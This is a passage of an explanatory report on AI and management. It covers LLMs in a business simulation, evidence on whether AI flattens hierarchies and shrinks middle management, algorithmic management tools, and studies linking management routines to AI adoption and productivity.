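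The newer models earned high profits from the old technology and invested too little in the new one. They were also fired earlier, but the pattern was similar in a version without firing. Part of the apparent decline comes from the scoring, which averages three measures. A player with 0.9 for profit, 0.3 for revenue and 0 for the new technology averages 0.4 and ranks below one with 0.5 on all three. An owner who wanted profit over eight years might prefer the first player, and the instructions didn't specify which goal mattered.

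Allen and McDonald checked this by telling the models to emphasise the new technology. GPT-5 improved slightly but still fell short of the best results from smaller models under the original instructions. The smaller models now focused on the new technology too much, neglected the old business and lost their jobs early. The wording of the goal can therefore matter as much as the choice of model.

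The students are only a rough benchmark, because their course on this kind of problem probably helped them and some may have used AI despite instructions not to. Newer models have since replaced all of those tested, and the drop in late 2025 shows that a model's strategic ability doesn't necessarily rise with its general ability.

The simulation also leaves out much of a chief executive's work. The designers had already chosen the two technologies, and the player couldn't invent a third or sell the company. Each year the models received all the relevant figures in a tidy form and returned 14 numbers and an explanation. They didn't have to persuade a board, keep a good engineer from leaving or find out that a sales report was wrong. Price pressure from competitors was scripted and didn't respond to the player's moves.

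Real customers can also exploit a manager's weaknesses. When Anthropic let its Claude Sonnet 3.7 model run a small vending business in its San Francisco office, the model sold items at a loss, gave some away and soon lost money, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. The trial covered one shop, with no human-run shop for comparison, and the model is several generations old. Still, the trial showed a kind of failure that a simulation with scripted customers would probably miss.

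## Has AI reduced the number of managers or changed their work?

Most managers supervise one or more teams, pass information up and instructions down, and check that the work gets done, but don't set strategy. AI can now do parts of this supervisory work, and many forecasters expect it to remove middle managers, who have staff below them and a boss above them. In firms that invested in AI during the 2010s, managers did come to make up a slightly smaller share of staff. Job advertisements for middle managers have fallen sharply since 2022, but there is little evidence that generative AI is the main cause.

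### Why theory points both ways

Suppose each area manager in the bakery chain works 40 hours a week and spends four hours on each shop: two answering questions, one collecting figures and one checking quality. Each manager can look after ten shops, so a chain of 60 shops needs six managers. If AI answers half the questions and collects all the figures, each shop takes two hours and the chain needs three managers.

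But staff who use AI may produce more for a manager to check, such as new recipes, discounts and advertisements every week. If checking rises from one hour to three, each shop takes four hours again and the chain still needs six area managers. It would also need six if AI saved it enough money to open 60 more shops.

Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2022), in *Firm Investments in Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Changes in Workforce Composition*, describe economic research on why AI might reduce or increase the number of managers. In a model by Luis Garicano and Esteban Rossi-Hansberg, easier access to knowledge lets workers solve more problems themselves, so each manager can supervise more people (a wider span of control). But firms often add layers of management as they grow, and AI may help them grow.

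Earlier information technology let workers and junior managers handle more problems themselves, while communication technology made it easier to refer decisions upwards. A chatbot could have either effect, since it can answer a shop assistant's question or send head office a summary of what every shop did that day. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) reviews this research and concludes that it doesn't imply AI must reduce the layers of management in every firm.

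### Flatter firms in the 2010s

Babina and colleagues studied about 1,200 American listed companies outside the technology sector from 2010 to 2018, when business AI was mostly predictive. Companies rarely publish what they spend on AI, so the researchers instead estimated the share of each company's staff who had the skills to build it. They first used 180 million job advertisements to measure how often each of about 15,000 skills appeared alongside core AI terms such as "machine learning". A core AI term appeared in 96.5% of the advertisements that asked for "recurrent neural network", compared with 0.3% of those that asked for "Microsoft Office". They then searched a large collection of résumés for the 67 terms most closely tied to AI to identify employees with these skills.

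Software also sorted the jobs on the résumés into levels. The table shows how the mix of levels changed in companies where the share of AI workers grew by one standard deviation more than elsewhere. The researchers report the changes as percentages, but the three shares add up to 100%, so the changes must be in percentage points.

| Level | Approximate share of staff | Change, 2010–2018 |
|---|---|---|
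| Junior (supervises nobody) | 69% | +1.6 points |
| Middle (team leads and middle managers) | 20% | −0.8 points |
| Senior (department heads and executives) | 11% | −0.7 to −0.8 points |

In a company of 1,000 people, that means about 192 middle-level staff instead of 200. Growth of just over 4% would bring the number back to 200, and earlier work by the same researchers found that companies investing in AI grew faster. Many of these companies may therefore have become flatter while employing more managers than before.

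It is hard to show that AI caused the flattening. A new chief executive might hire AI specialists and remove a layer of management as two parts of one plan, without either causing the other. The researchers found that a company's hierarchy in 2010 did not predict how much it later invested in AI. The results also barely changed when they adjusted for company size, research spending, local labour markets and sales growth, or left AI workers out of the count, but none of these checks rules out a shared plan.

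The researchers' best attempt to show that AI investment caused flatter hierarchies relies on companies' ties to universities. Some universities were strong in AI research long before companies took an interest. Companies that already employed many of their science and engineering graduates in 2010 found it easier to hire AI specialists later. Those ties predate any plan to restructure in the 2010s, and the extra AI investment they produced was also associated with a flatter hierarchy. This supports a causal effect, provided that the ties didn't flatten companies in some other way. For example, they may also have brought in other able graduates who needed little supervision. The researchers adjusted for ties to universities that were highly ranked or strong in other computer science, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

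### More advertisements for managers

Job advertisements seem to show demand for managers rising with AI adoption. *AI adoption and the demand for managerial expertise*, by Alekseeva, Azar and colleagues, used 375 million advertisements from 2010 to 2022. It found that American firms with more AI adoption advertised more management jobs, and that these made up a larger share of their vacancies. *AI is increasing demand for managers*, a summary by Giné, one of the researchers, puts the difference at 2.5–7.5% more management vacancies for each percentage point of AI adoption. The link was strongest in manufacturing.

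The working paper concluded that AI "drives" demand for managers. The published version, *Artificial intelligence adoption and the demand for managerial expertise*, reports only a correlation, which is all this kind of comparison can establish.

The two studies may both be right, because advertisements measure hiring and résumés show who is in the job. A firm will advertise more management jobs without employing more managers if its managers leave more often, or if it replaces managers who are good at budgets with managers who are good at sales. Some people with "manager" in their job title, such as account managers, may not supervise anyone. The résumés are therefore better evidence on the number of managers.

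The job advertisements are more useful for seeing how managers' work changed. Firms with more AI asked managers less often for skills in budgeting, planning and staff management, and more often for creativity, sales management and the ability to deal with people outside their team.

### Maintainers who got an AI coding tool

The best-known study of generative AI and management tasks is about maintainers, the programmers in charge of open-source projects, whose software anyone is free to use and change. Maintainers are not managers in the usual sense, but as well as writing code they sort through bug reports, assign work and review changes that other people propose. This leaves some maintainers of popular projects too little time for programming.

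Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI and the Nature of Work*, studied what happened when GitHub, which hosts most open-source projects, gave some maintainers its AI tool Copilot for free. Copilot suggested code as the programmer typed, using OpenAI's GPT-3 models at the time. From June 2022 GitHub ranked projects by a secret formula and offered free access to the maintainers of those above a cut-off, while most other people paid $10 a month.

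If the cut-off were 1,000th place, the projects ranked 990th and 1,010th would be very similar, but only the first would qualify. Comparing maintainers just above and below a cut-off is called a regression discontinuity design. It comes close to random assignment as long as nobody can manipulate the ranking. Maintainers didn't know the formula or the cut-off, and the researchers found no sign of projects bunching on the qualifying side.

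Coding made up about 44% of maintainers' recorded activity without free access and 5.4 points more with it. Project management's share fell by 10 points from about 40%, and other activities made up the difference. Maintainers with free access also worked with fewer people and tried more new projects. The shift was larger among less experienced and less prominent maintainers, and it lasted through both years of data but weakened after the first.

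The direction of this shift is easier to believe than its size. Free access raised the share of maintainers who ever used Copilot from about 10% to about 16%. Even if all the additional users had given up project management entirely, the average would have fallen by about 6.5 points, not the estimated 10, unless they did far more of this work than others. Colleagues' use of Copilot may explain part of the difference, because everyone in charge of a qualifying project got access together, and one person's use could leave fewer problems for the rest. Projects just above and below the line may also have differed in some way that the researchers' checks missed.

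The results apply only partly to managers in firms. The shift was similar among maintainers who used a company email address, which suggests that it isn't limited to volunteers. But a maintainer doesn't hire people, set their pay or answer for their results, and can leave a request unanswered for a month, which a team leader usually can't. The study also had no data on work in private projects, where about half of Copilot use probably took place.

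The finding applies best to technical leads who both supervise and produce. It suggests that AI that helps with production work will lead them to shift back toward it. Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that AI could flatten hierarchies, but they didn't measure them. One of the five researchers worked for GitHub and another for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

### Software that does a supervisor's work

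Algorithmic management affects supervisors more directly because the software takes over tasks they used to do. The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) reports a survey that asked more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries whether their firms used any of 15 kinds of tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers.

| Share of managers whose firm has a tool | Any tool | To instruct | To monitor | To evaluate |
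|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 90% | about 90% | about 90% | about 90% |
| France, Germany, Italy and Spain (average) | 79% | 69% | 67% | 35% |
| Japan | 40% | 25% | 32% | 11% |

The instruction tools assign schedules and tasks. The monitoring tools track things like working time, speed, location or the tone of phone calls. The evaluation tools set targets, keep leaderboards, and reward or punish performance. More than three quarters of American managers said their firm had at least ten of the 15 tools. Across all six countries, tools that reward good work (23%) were more common than tools that punish poor work (14%).

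These figures are much higher than the share of firms that use AI because the survey also counts tools that don't use it. The OECD's definition covers software that collects data on workers without processing it, so an electronic time clock would count. The survey shows that software now does some supervisory work in most large Western economies, but not how much of that software is AI.

Of the managers who used the tools, 60% said their own decisions had improved, mainly because they had more information, decided faster and had more freedom to decide. Nearly two thirds also had at least one concern. The most common were that nobody was clearly accountable for a wrong decision (28%), that they couldn't follow the software's reasoning (27%) and that it didn't protect workers' health adequately (27%). American managers tended to think the tools reduced bias, while those in Europe and Japan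 were more likely to see no effect or an increase.

Managers' views of their own decisions are weak evidence that the decisions got better. Recruiters who overruled the hiring test in the 15-firm study presumably also thought they were choosing well. The concerns about accountability and reasoning are more informative, since managers have little reason to invent them. The survey can't show whether firms cut managers after buying the tools, because it included only managers who still had jobs.

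Managers' reports suggest that their work has changed. Sixty percent of managers said analytical skills had become more important, while 3% said they had become less important. Almost a third also reported a greater need for social skills, such as listening and resolving conflicts.

*Skill Deprioritization* (Devigili, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2026) tracked the job advertisements of 1,820 listed American companies around the release of ChatGPT and compared companies whose jobs were more and less exposed to generative AI. In the more exposed companies, demand fell by 21.3% for coordination skills and by 23% for skills in dividing work into tasks. Demand for monitoring skills also fell, while demand for skills in staffing, incentives and conflict resolution did not clearly change. The declines grew after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023.

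These companies can hardly have reorganised so quickly, and the researchers interpret the results as signs of what firms expected AI to do. A company counts as "exposed" if AI could in principle help with its jobs, whether or not it used AI. Exposed companies do more office work than others. If they were cutting back on office hiring anyway, for instance because interest rates had risen, the method would wrongly attribute some of the decline to ChatGPT.

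### Are middle managers disappearing?

In the most quoted forecast, the research and advisory firm Gartner (2024) predicted that through 2026, 20% of organisations would use AI to flatten their structure, eliminating more than half of their middle management positions. If those organisations were of typical size, this would eliminate at least one in ten middle management jobs across all organisations.

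With 2026 almost over, the forecast has almost certainly failed in the United States. About 25% of American firms used AI this autumn, so four in five of them would have had to halve their middle management for the total to reach 20% of all firms. Firms with at least 250 staff are a fairer test, because many small firms have no middle managers. About 41% of these larger firms used AI, so roughly half of the users would have had to make such cuts. Yet in the Census Bureau's supplement last winter, only 10% of firms using AI said it had replaced any task that an employee used to do. Cybersecurity Dive reports that, by Gartner's own count, 75–80% of the company's past predictions have come true.

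CNBC's *Middle Managers Are Getting Laid Off* cites a 2025 survey of 15,000 professionals by the consultancy Korn Ferry, in which 41% said their company had trimmed its management layers. This is a share of employees rather than companies, so one reorganisation at a very large employer can produce many of the positive answers. The survey figure also doesn't show how many managers lost their jobs or whether AI was the reason, and a company can remove one layer while adding people to another. CNBC also cites an analysis in which middle managers made up a third of all layoffs in 2023, when fewer than 4% of American firms used AI to produce goods or services.

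Payroll records and job advertisements are better evidence, and they show a real change. Axios' *Middle managers fade as AI rises* (2025) reports that 8,500 small businesses using the payroll company Gusto had nearly six workers per manager in 2025, up from a little over three in 2019. But the comparison starts more than three years before ChatGPT, and the typical manager at a small firm is probably not a middle manager.

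Job advertisements for middle managers were about 42% lower in late 2025 than in April 2022, according to data from the workforce analytics company Revelio Labs reported by Quartz. Advertisements peaked in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT came out, so something else must have started the decline. Measuring from the peak also makes the fall look as large as possible. Showing that the fall was specific to middle managers would require comparing their advertisements with those for all other jobs over the same months.

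Larger payroll data suggest that AI has mostly affected young workers rather than managers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP covering millions of American workers up to June 2026. Employment of people aged 22–25 in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers, who include most middle managers, showed no comparable gap. According to ABC 17 News, company data from the pay specialist Pave also show management jobs disappearing more slowly than many entry-level ones.

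Firms that spend heavily on AI may differ from the wider economy. *A New Look at AI’s Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) linked AI spending at 21,559 American firms to workforce records. The heaviest spenders increased their staff by about 10% after adopting generative AI, and their entry-level staff by 12%. Other jobs therefore grew more slowly, but probably still grew. This resembles the pattern of the 2010s, when firms became flatter by adding juniors. AI may not have caused the growth, though, since firms that expect to grow have more reason to buy AI and more money to spend on it.

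### Cuts caused by AI and cuts announced with it

Imagine that the bakery chain buys an AI reporting tool in March, dismisses three of its six area managers in April and mentions AI in the announcement. The tool may have taken over half of the managers' work. The chain may also have needed the money to pay for the tool, or expected the tool to do the work later. Or it may have wanted to cut costs anyway and decided to supervise its shops less. In every case, the remaining managers each have twenty shops instead of ten, so even accurate data on the span of control can't identify the cause.

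Alex Goryachev, who writes about AI and management, gives an example that mixes at least two of these motives. Amazon cut 14,000 corporate jobs to reduce its layers of management and redirect money to AI. Amazon's plan to spend more on AI was one reason for the cuts, but that isn't evidence that AI now does the work of the people who left.

The workload of the remaining managers is a better clue, because managers with larger teams should be about as busy as before if AI has taken over the work. ABC 17 News reports that their workloads are growing as business leaders use AI to remove layers of middle management, which would mean that AI has not taken over all of the work. But its evidence is Pave's figures on the span of control, and a manager with more staff isn't necessarily busier if AI does part of the job. Goryachev summarises research at two consulting firms, where middle managers ended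 up checking AI's output and catching its errors without any change of role or title. This fits the prediction that AI creates more to check, but the research covers only two firms in an industry that mostly produces documents.

Managers' accounts of AI's success are unreliable evidence here. *In Weak Job Market, Middle Managers Increasingly Forced to Feign AI Success* (Enriquez, 2026) describes pressure on them to make AI projects look successful. A senior executive who relies on such reports could cut a layer of management because they believe AI has replaced it.

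Rehiring would expose some of these mistakes. Gartner (2026) now warns firms against cutting too deeply and too soon, and predicts that by 2029 they will need to rehire 30% of the employees they laid off because of AI, often at a much higher cost. This is also a forecast, and Gartner previously expected a fifth of organisations to have halved their middle management by now.

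## Do well-managed firms adopt AI first, and what happens to their routines afterwards?

In British and American surveys, firms that already track their performance and set clear targets are modestly more likely to use AI. Researchers know much less about what AI then does to those routines. The main evidence comes from American factories in 2021, where older plants that adopted AI seem to have dropped some of the routines that made them productive. The researchers inferred this by comparing plants and did not observe the change directly.

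### How researchers score management

The US Management and Organizational Practices Survey and the UK Management and Expectations Survey give managers a list of possible answers to each question about how their plant or firm works. Each answer earns between 0, for the least structured, and 1, for the most structured. The score is the average over all the questions. These are examples of what the surveys cover:

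| Subject of the question | Answer that scores 0 | Answer that scores 1 |
|---|---|---|
| What happens after a problem in production | Nobody acts | Staff fix it, prevent a repeat and have a process for anticipating other problems |
| Number of key performance indicators, such as waste or late orders | None | Ten or more |
| How often staff who aren't managers review the indicators | Never | Hourly or more often |
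| Who knows the production targets | Only senior managers | All managers and most production workers |
| Basis for promotion | Mainly things like length of service or family connections | Only performance and ability |

Suppose the bakery chain's central bakery is scored on five questions. It fixes problems and prevents repeats but doesn't look for new ones (⅔), tracks five indicators (⅔), never shows them to the bakers (0), tells everyone the targets (1) and promotes people on ability (1). Its average score is 0.67. The full UK score uses 16 questions on continuous improvement, performance indicators, targets and employment practices.

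The score measures only structure, so a firm that tracks ten useless indicators scores as well on the question about indicators as one that tracks ten useful ones. But before AI arrived, researchers had linked higher scores to higher productivity, profits and innovation. A field experiment in Indian factories provides some of the best evidence that the routines themselves help. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) calculate from its results that raising the score by one standard deviation increases total factor productivity by about 60%.

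The benefits of a technology can also depend on an organization's routines. Silicon Continent's *What explains heterogeneity in AI adoption?* describes a study of nearly all American police departments from 1987 to 2003. Departments that bought computers and introduced regular meetings where commanders had to answer for the crime figures in their area solved more crimes, with a clearance rate 3.2 percentage points higher, while those that bought computers without changing their management saw no improvement.

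### British firms' scores in 2020 and AI use in 2023

In *More than just plug and play*, Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested whether the score also predicts AI use. They linked firms' answers to the UK survey in 2020 with their answers in 2023, when the survey first asked about AI. Their main comparison covers 1,292 firms. About a third used AI in 2023, and the rest thought AI could apply to their business but had neither tested nor used it.

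Among firms of similar size, age, industry, region and productivity, a management score 0.1 higher in 2020 was associated with a 2.6-percentage-point higher chance of using AI in 2023. A firm one standard deviation above the average was about four percentage points more likely to use it, a real but small difference. Firms that used AI had averaged 0.61 in 2020 and those that didn't had averaged 0.59, so the score was a weak predictor of which firms would adopt it.

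Answers to the questions on indicators and targets predicted AI use best. Answers on continuous improvement and employment practices were more weakly linked to it, and those links could be due to chance. The result held after the researchers adjusted for how much data analysis each firm did. But the estimates for the four groups of questions are imprecise, and their ranking could easily change in another sample. Coyle and colleagues suggest that monitoring routines help a firm judge whether an AI tool works and coordinate the people who have to use it. A firm that already measures waste in every shop, for instance, can see within weeks whether a forecasting tool has reduced it.

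Coyle and colleagues also report that the score predicts AI use but not the use of robots, specialised software or specialised equipment. They take this as a sign that AI needs a particular kind of management, and that a high score doesn't just reflect being good at everything. The claim depends heavily on which firms they count. Their main comparison leaves out firms that called a technology "not applicable", while the last column of the table counts them as non-users.

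| Technology | Share using it, among users and firms that could use it but hadn't tried | Effect of a score 0.1 higher, main comparison | Effect when "not applicable" counts as non-use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 32% | +2.6 points | +2.1 points |
| Cloud computing | 93% | +1.2 | +3.0 |
| Specialised software | 93% | +0.1 | +3.0 |
| Specialised equipment | 89% | +0.2 | +1.6 |
| Robots | 40% | −0.2 | +0.7 |

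In the main comparison, nearly every firm that could use specialised software already did, so the management score had almost no variation to predict. When the "not applicable" firms are included, the score predicts software use better than AI use. Robots are a fairer comparison because many firms that could use them don't, and AI looks different from robots whether or not the "not applicable" firms are included.

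Leaving out the firms that answered "not applicable" makes more sense for industrial robots, which an accountant has no use for, than for AI. Half of the firms in the linked data said AI didn't apply to them, even though the survey's examples of AI that year included chatbots. Some of their managers may not have looked into whether it did, which could be a result of weak management.

Measuring management three years before AI use makes it less likely that AI caused the higher scores. It doesn't rule this out, because the 2020 survey didn't ask about AI and some firms may already have been using it. An ambitious owner might also introduce both targets and AI, without either causing the other. Still, the finding suggests that simple comparisons of AI users with non-users overstate AI's benefits, because better-managed firms are more likely to adopt it.

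Whether a firm adopts AI may depend on who makes decisions as well as how the firm monitors them. Among 574 firms with several sites, those where only head office could launch new products were 5.6 percentage points less likely to use AI than those where individual sites could, comparing firms with similar management scores. People close to the work may be better at spotting uses for AI. But some firms, such as franchises, may give their sites more freedom and try more new things for unrelated reasons, and Coyle and colleagues don't claim that decentralising would cause a firm to adopt AI.

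### Managers' influence on whether staff use AI

Staff may use AI without their firm's knowledge, so for *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked workers directly in the United States and six European countries. In early 2026, 43% of American workers used generative AI for their job, compared with 32% of the Europeans.

Silicon Continent reports a correlation of 0.81 between countries' AI use and their firms' scores in the World Management Survey, which relies on interviews with managers. But countries differ in many other ways, including income, and Bick and colleagues find that more firms use AI in richer European countries. The correlation alone is therefore weak evidence about the role of management.

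Bick and colleagues' comparison between workers is more informative. They asked each worker whether the firm rewards good performance, promotes on merit and deals with poor performance. Workers whose firms scored one standard deviation higher on these practices were 9.6 percentage points more likely to use AI, after adjusting for country, industry, firm size and the workers' own characteristics. Workers also used AI more where the firm encouraged it and provided tools, but training did not predict use. Differences in workers, industries and encouragement together accounted for nearly all of the gap in AI use between the United States and Europe. However, the same workers reported both their firm's practices and their own AI use, and a firm may start encouraging AI because its staff already use it.

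Personnel routines matter more here than in the British firms, where their link to AI use was unclear. In American factories, McElheran and colleagues found that plants with more structured personnel routines used slightly less AI. One plausible reason for the difference is that office workers can start using a chatbot on their own, and have more reason to if the firm rewards results, whereas the plant decides whether to install a camera system that checks products for defects.

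Makridis (2026), in *The Organizational Transmission of AI*, used surveys of more than 30,000 American employees between 2023 and early 2026. Employees who said their organisation had a clear AI strategy were 27 percentage points more likely to use AI several times a week. By 2026, about a quarter of employees strongly agreed that their employer had communicated a clear strategy. Those who got useful feedback at work were more likely to see the strategy as clear, so employees may be judging it more by how their own manager talks to them than by official announcements.

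A clear strategy also went with better experiences of AI. Frequent users who saw no clear strategy reported more burnout than people who didn't use AI. Among those who saw one, the difference was about a third as large, and frequent users were also more engaged in their work. Makridis, who works for Gallup, the polling company that runs the surveys, followed the same people over time and found a similar but weaker pattern for engagement. However, frequent users have more reason to notice and remember their employer's AI strategy, so the 27 points probably overstate what a manager could achieve by announcing one.

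### AI in American factories in 2021

To study what AI does to a firm's results, which surveys of workers can't show, McElheran and colleagues worked with the Census Bureau to add questions on AI to the 2021 round of the US management survey. The law requires plants to answer, and 68% did. The researchers linked the answers from about 28,500 plants to official records of their output, staff and equipment.

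The survey defined AI as a system that learns from its environment and makes predictions, recommendations or decisions. Managers reported whether they used it for each of six purposes, including quality control, equipment maintenance and sales forecasting, and whether they used particular technologies such as machine vision. When the responses were weighted to represent the roughly 300,000 American plants, 22.8% of plants used any AI, and the average plant relied on it for only about 8% of its production.

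Far more plants, 65%, used predictive analytics, meaning models that forecast from past data. This category is wider than predictive AI because it includes ordinary statistical methods that don't learn by themselves. McElheran and colleagues cite earlier research in which predictive analytics raised productivity mainly in plants that make a few products in large volumes. A factory that bakes the same loaf every day has much more past data to learn from than one that makes wedding cakes to order.

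McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, found that larger plants and those with more structured production routines used more AI, which agrees with the British result on monitoring. A plant's past productivity did not predict whether it used AI. The link with routines was again weak. Plants whose routines were one standard deviation more structured used only 0.04 standard deviations more AI, while the same increase in the use of predictive analytics was associated with 0.39 more. Plants that already relied on forecasts had much of the data and experience needed to use AI.

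### The loss after adoption

McElheran and colleagues combined each plant's answers on AI into one index and compared the output of plants that were one standard deviation apart on it. The result changed completely as they adjusted for more differences between the plants:

| Differences adjusted for | Gap in output for plants with one standard deviation more AI |
|---|---|
| Use of other data analysis | +10% |
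| Also spending on computers and cloud services | +8% |
| Also size, industry, energy use and whether the firm has several plants | +0.6%, could be chance |
| Also management, staff skills, type of production and age | −0.3%, could be chance |
| Also machinery and buildings | −1.3% |

The last row compares plants with the same staff and equipment, so it measures total factor productivity. The unrounded loss is 1.33%, just large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. Without the adjustments, AI would have appeared to raise output by a tenth, mostly because large plants used more AI.

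McElheran and colleagues could adjust only for what they could measure, so they also used an instrumental variable, which is something that affects how likely a plant is to use AI but has no other effect on its productivity. They chose whether the manager had listed a lack of AI expertise as a barrier to adoption. They reasoned that having someone who understands AI makes adoption easier, but is partly luck and doesn't otherwise affect how well a factory runs.

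Plants where the manager did not list this barrier scored 0.083 standard deviations higher on the AI index, and their output per worker was about 6% lower. If AI explains that whole gap, scaling up to a full standard deviation of AI, which is 12 times as much, gives a loss of 54% in output per worker, or 44% in total factor productivity. The average plant would lose about $11 million, its entire profit.

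The 44% is an estimate for marginal adopters, not a forecast for a typical factory. Marginal adopters are plants that used more AI only because they had the expertise, and they make up about 3% of the sample. Compared with the average plant, they were more likely to belong to a firm with several plants, but 60% less likely to be highly digitalised and about half as likely to share a site with the firm's headquarters. They probably had poor data for the AI to learn from and little help nearby. Plants that would have adopted AI in any case, usually because they had better data and expected larger gains, don't affect the estimate.

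The estimate may also be too large for the marginal adopters, because multiplying by 12 magnifies any error. Only 12% of managers listed a lack of expertise, and they may have looked seriously at AI and also run better plants. The other plants would then be less productive for reasons unrelated to AI, but the method would attribute the difference to AI.

Expertise didn't go with more AI use in two groups: plants that make small batches to order, and firms with a single plant. If expertise were linked to productivity in some other way, a productivity gap should have appeared in these groups too. The gaps were only 1–2% and could be due to chance. This supports the method, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a 6% gap.

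A more believable estimate of the typical productivity loss comes from separate data on about 55,000 manufacturing firms in 2012 and 2017. The researchers assumed that no firm used AI in 2012 and compared each firm with its own past. Firms with one standard deviation more AI in 2017 had lost about 2%. Some may have adopted AI because business was already getting worse, so AI may not have caused all of this loss.

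### Growth among early adopters

McElheran and colleagues then followed firms from 2017 to 2021. Over those four years, firms with one standard deviation more AI in 2017 grew faster by 0.8 percentage points in employment, 0.5 in sales and 0.3 in sales per worker. The productivity J-curve predicts this pattern of a loss followed by faster growth.

The recovery was small, though. The gain of 0.3% in sales per worker was less than a fifth of the earlier loss of about 2%, although the two figures measure productivity slightly differently. The data can't show when, or whether, the average adopter made a net gain. They also include only firms that survived until 2021, so any that failed partly because of AI are missing. McElheran and colleagues say that their growth estimates are probably too favourable.

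The estimates for 2012 to 2017 imply that AI raised productivity at firms younger than about 13 years and lowered it at older ones. Productivity losses were also smaller at firms that wanted to grow by entering new markets or launching new products, but not at firms competing mainly on cost.

The loss may also be smaller for a whole firm than for the plant that installs AI. Using the same instrumental-variable method, the researchers estimate that output per worker was 40% higher at plants that did not use AI but belonged to firms that used it elsewhere. These plants might benefit from lessons learned at the others without going through the disruption themselves. The 40% estimate warrants at least as much caution as the 44%.

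### Older plants that dropped their routines

The most direct evidence on whether AI changes management comes from plants at least 25 years old. In the instrumental-variable estimates, nearly all of the productivity loss occurred at these plants, where one standard deviation more AI reduced productivity by 68%. Younger plants had no clear loss. When McElheran and colleagues applied the same method to management scores, one standard deviation more AI lowered older plants' scores by 0.83 standard deviations relative to those of younger plants, which did not clearly change.

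The largest falls were in two routines from the table at the start of this section, both of which involve people on the factory floor. Non-managers reviewed performance indicators less often, and fewer employees knew the production targets.

McElheran and colleagues used the Indian experiment's estimate of what structured management is worth to calculate how much of the lost productivity this explains. By that estimate, a fall of 0.83 standard deviations would lower productivity by about 32%. The December 2025 version of their paper compares this with the total loss of 68% and concludes that dropping routines explains about half. The April 2025 version used the same estimates but gave the share as about a third.

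The difference comes only from arithmetic. Losses compound, so a plant that loses 32% and then 52% of what remains ends up 68% below where it started. The first loss is about half of 68 and the second about three quarters, so the two shares add up to more than the whole loss. The April version used logarithms, which make successive losses add up correctly, so "about a third" is the better figure. It still assumes that the loss from dropping a routine in an old American plant equals the gain from adopting a similar one in India.

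The claim that older plants dropped the routines is also an inference. The researchers compared older plants that had more AI because they had the expertise with older plants that had less. They don't report earlier management scores for the same plants, so plants with low scores in 2021 may never have had the routines. The estimate also depends on the same instrumental variable as the 44% loss, and expertise made even less difference to AI use among older plants.

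In a simple comparison, though, plants with more structured production routines used more AI in 2021. Both findings could be true if well-run plants tend to adopt AI and some of the older ones then let their routines lapse. But most plants that use AI have not abandoned structured management.

### Why a plant might do this

McElheran and colleagues think the new system interferes with an old way of collecting workers' knowledge. They describe research on a car factory where workers wrote problems on whiteboards and managers used the notes to change how everyone worked. Suppose the central bakery has a board like this, and then installs a camera that rejects burnt loaves. The bakers no longer need to count burnt loaves, so they stop filling in the board. But the board also showed that the flour was damp after Tuesday deliveries, which the camera can't detect.

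The people who kept the routines going may also have left. The estimates show lower wages and fewer staff at older plants that adopted AI, though the fall in staff is less certain. Workers won't keep meeting to review the week's figures for long if most of the experienced ones have gone. Younger plants have less such experience to lose.

Many American factories also follow lean production, which keeps stocks of half-finished goods low so that faults show up quickly. AI systems that forecast demand work more naturally with larger stocks. The researchers found that plants held more half-finished goods after adopting AI, which could mean that the two approaches clash. The increase could also be ordinary disruption while staff learn a new system, in which case the lean routines might return.

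Part of the fall might come from the questionnaire. If software checks every indicator each second and alerts the right person, workers may truthfully answer that they never review indicators. The plant's score would then drop even though it monitors production more closely than before. Management practice would still have changed, because software had taken over part of it, but the lower score would not mean worse management. In that case, the lost routines would explain less of the lost productivity than the researchers calculate.

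### Before and after generative AI

The British data contain a hint of the opposite effect. Coyle and colleagues find that more parts of the management score are correlated with AI use when they use scores from 2023 instead of 2020. They suggest that adopting AI may have improved some firms' practices, but say other explanations are possible. The British firms come from most parts of the economy and could use chatbots by 2023, so their experience may differ from that of an old factory installing machine vision.

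The American management data stop in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out, so they don't cover generative AI. A firm doesn't have to rebuild a production line to use a chatbot, so the early loss may be smaller, but a chatbot could displace a routine just as easily. If the bakery chain's area managers start asking a chatbot to summarise each shop's figures, they may cancel the weekly call in which shop managers explained them.

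The UK survey would allow a more direct test, because many firms answered it in both 2020 and 2023. Coyle and colleagues used the two rounds to study which firms adopt AI, but did not examine what happened to those firms' routines afterwards. The survey has run every three years since 2017, so a 2026 round would cover firms that have had several years to use generative AI.

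## Have firms that use AI become more productive?

Most executives say AI hasn't yet changed their firm's productivity. Studies that match AI use to company accounts mostly find modest gains, which are clearer for firms that build AI than for firms that buy it. An experiment with start-ups suggests that firms with the same tools can get very different results, depending on whether they know where to use them.

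Most of this research measures labour productivity, meaning revenue or output per worker, because total factor productivity requires detailed records of equipment and materials.

### What executives report

Yotzov and colleagues also asked the executives in their four-country survey how AI had affected their own firms over the previous three years. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), 89% saw no effect on labour productivity and more than 90% saw none on employment. The average productivity gain was 0.29%. If all of that came from the 11% who saw an effect, their average gain was about 2.6%.

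The same executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, with 0.8% more output and 0.7% fewer staff. They expect about two thirds of the job losses to come from hiring fewer people. In the US, executives forecast a 2.3% productivity gain and 1.2% fewer jobs, while employees forecast a 0.9% productivity gain and 0.5% more jobs.

Executives have little practice in forecasting how AI will affect productivity, and more in forecasting whether their firms will use it at all. *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a 2026 paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, compared firms' plans to use AI with what they did six months later, according to TechInformed. In the third quarter of 2023, firms' answers implied that the share using AI would grow by over a quarter, but it grew by 14%. By late 2025 the forecast was almost exact. Firms took about two years to learn to predict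 their own AI use, which is much easier to observe than its effect on productivity.

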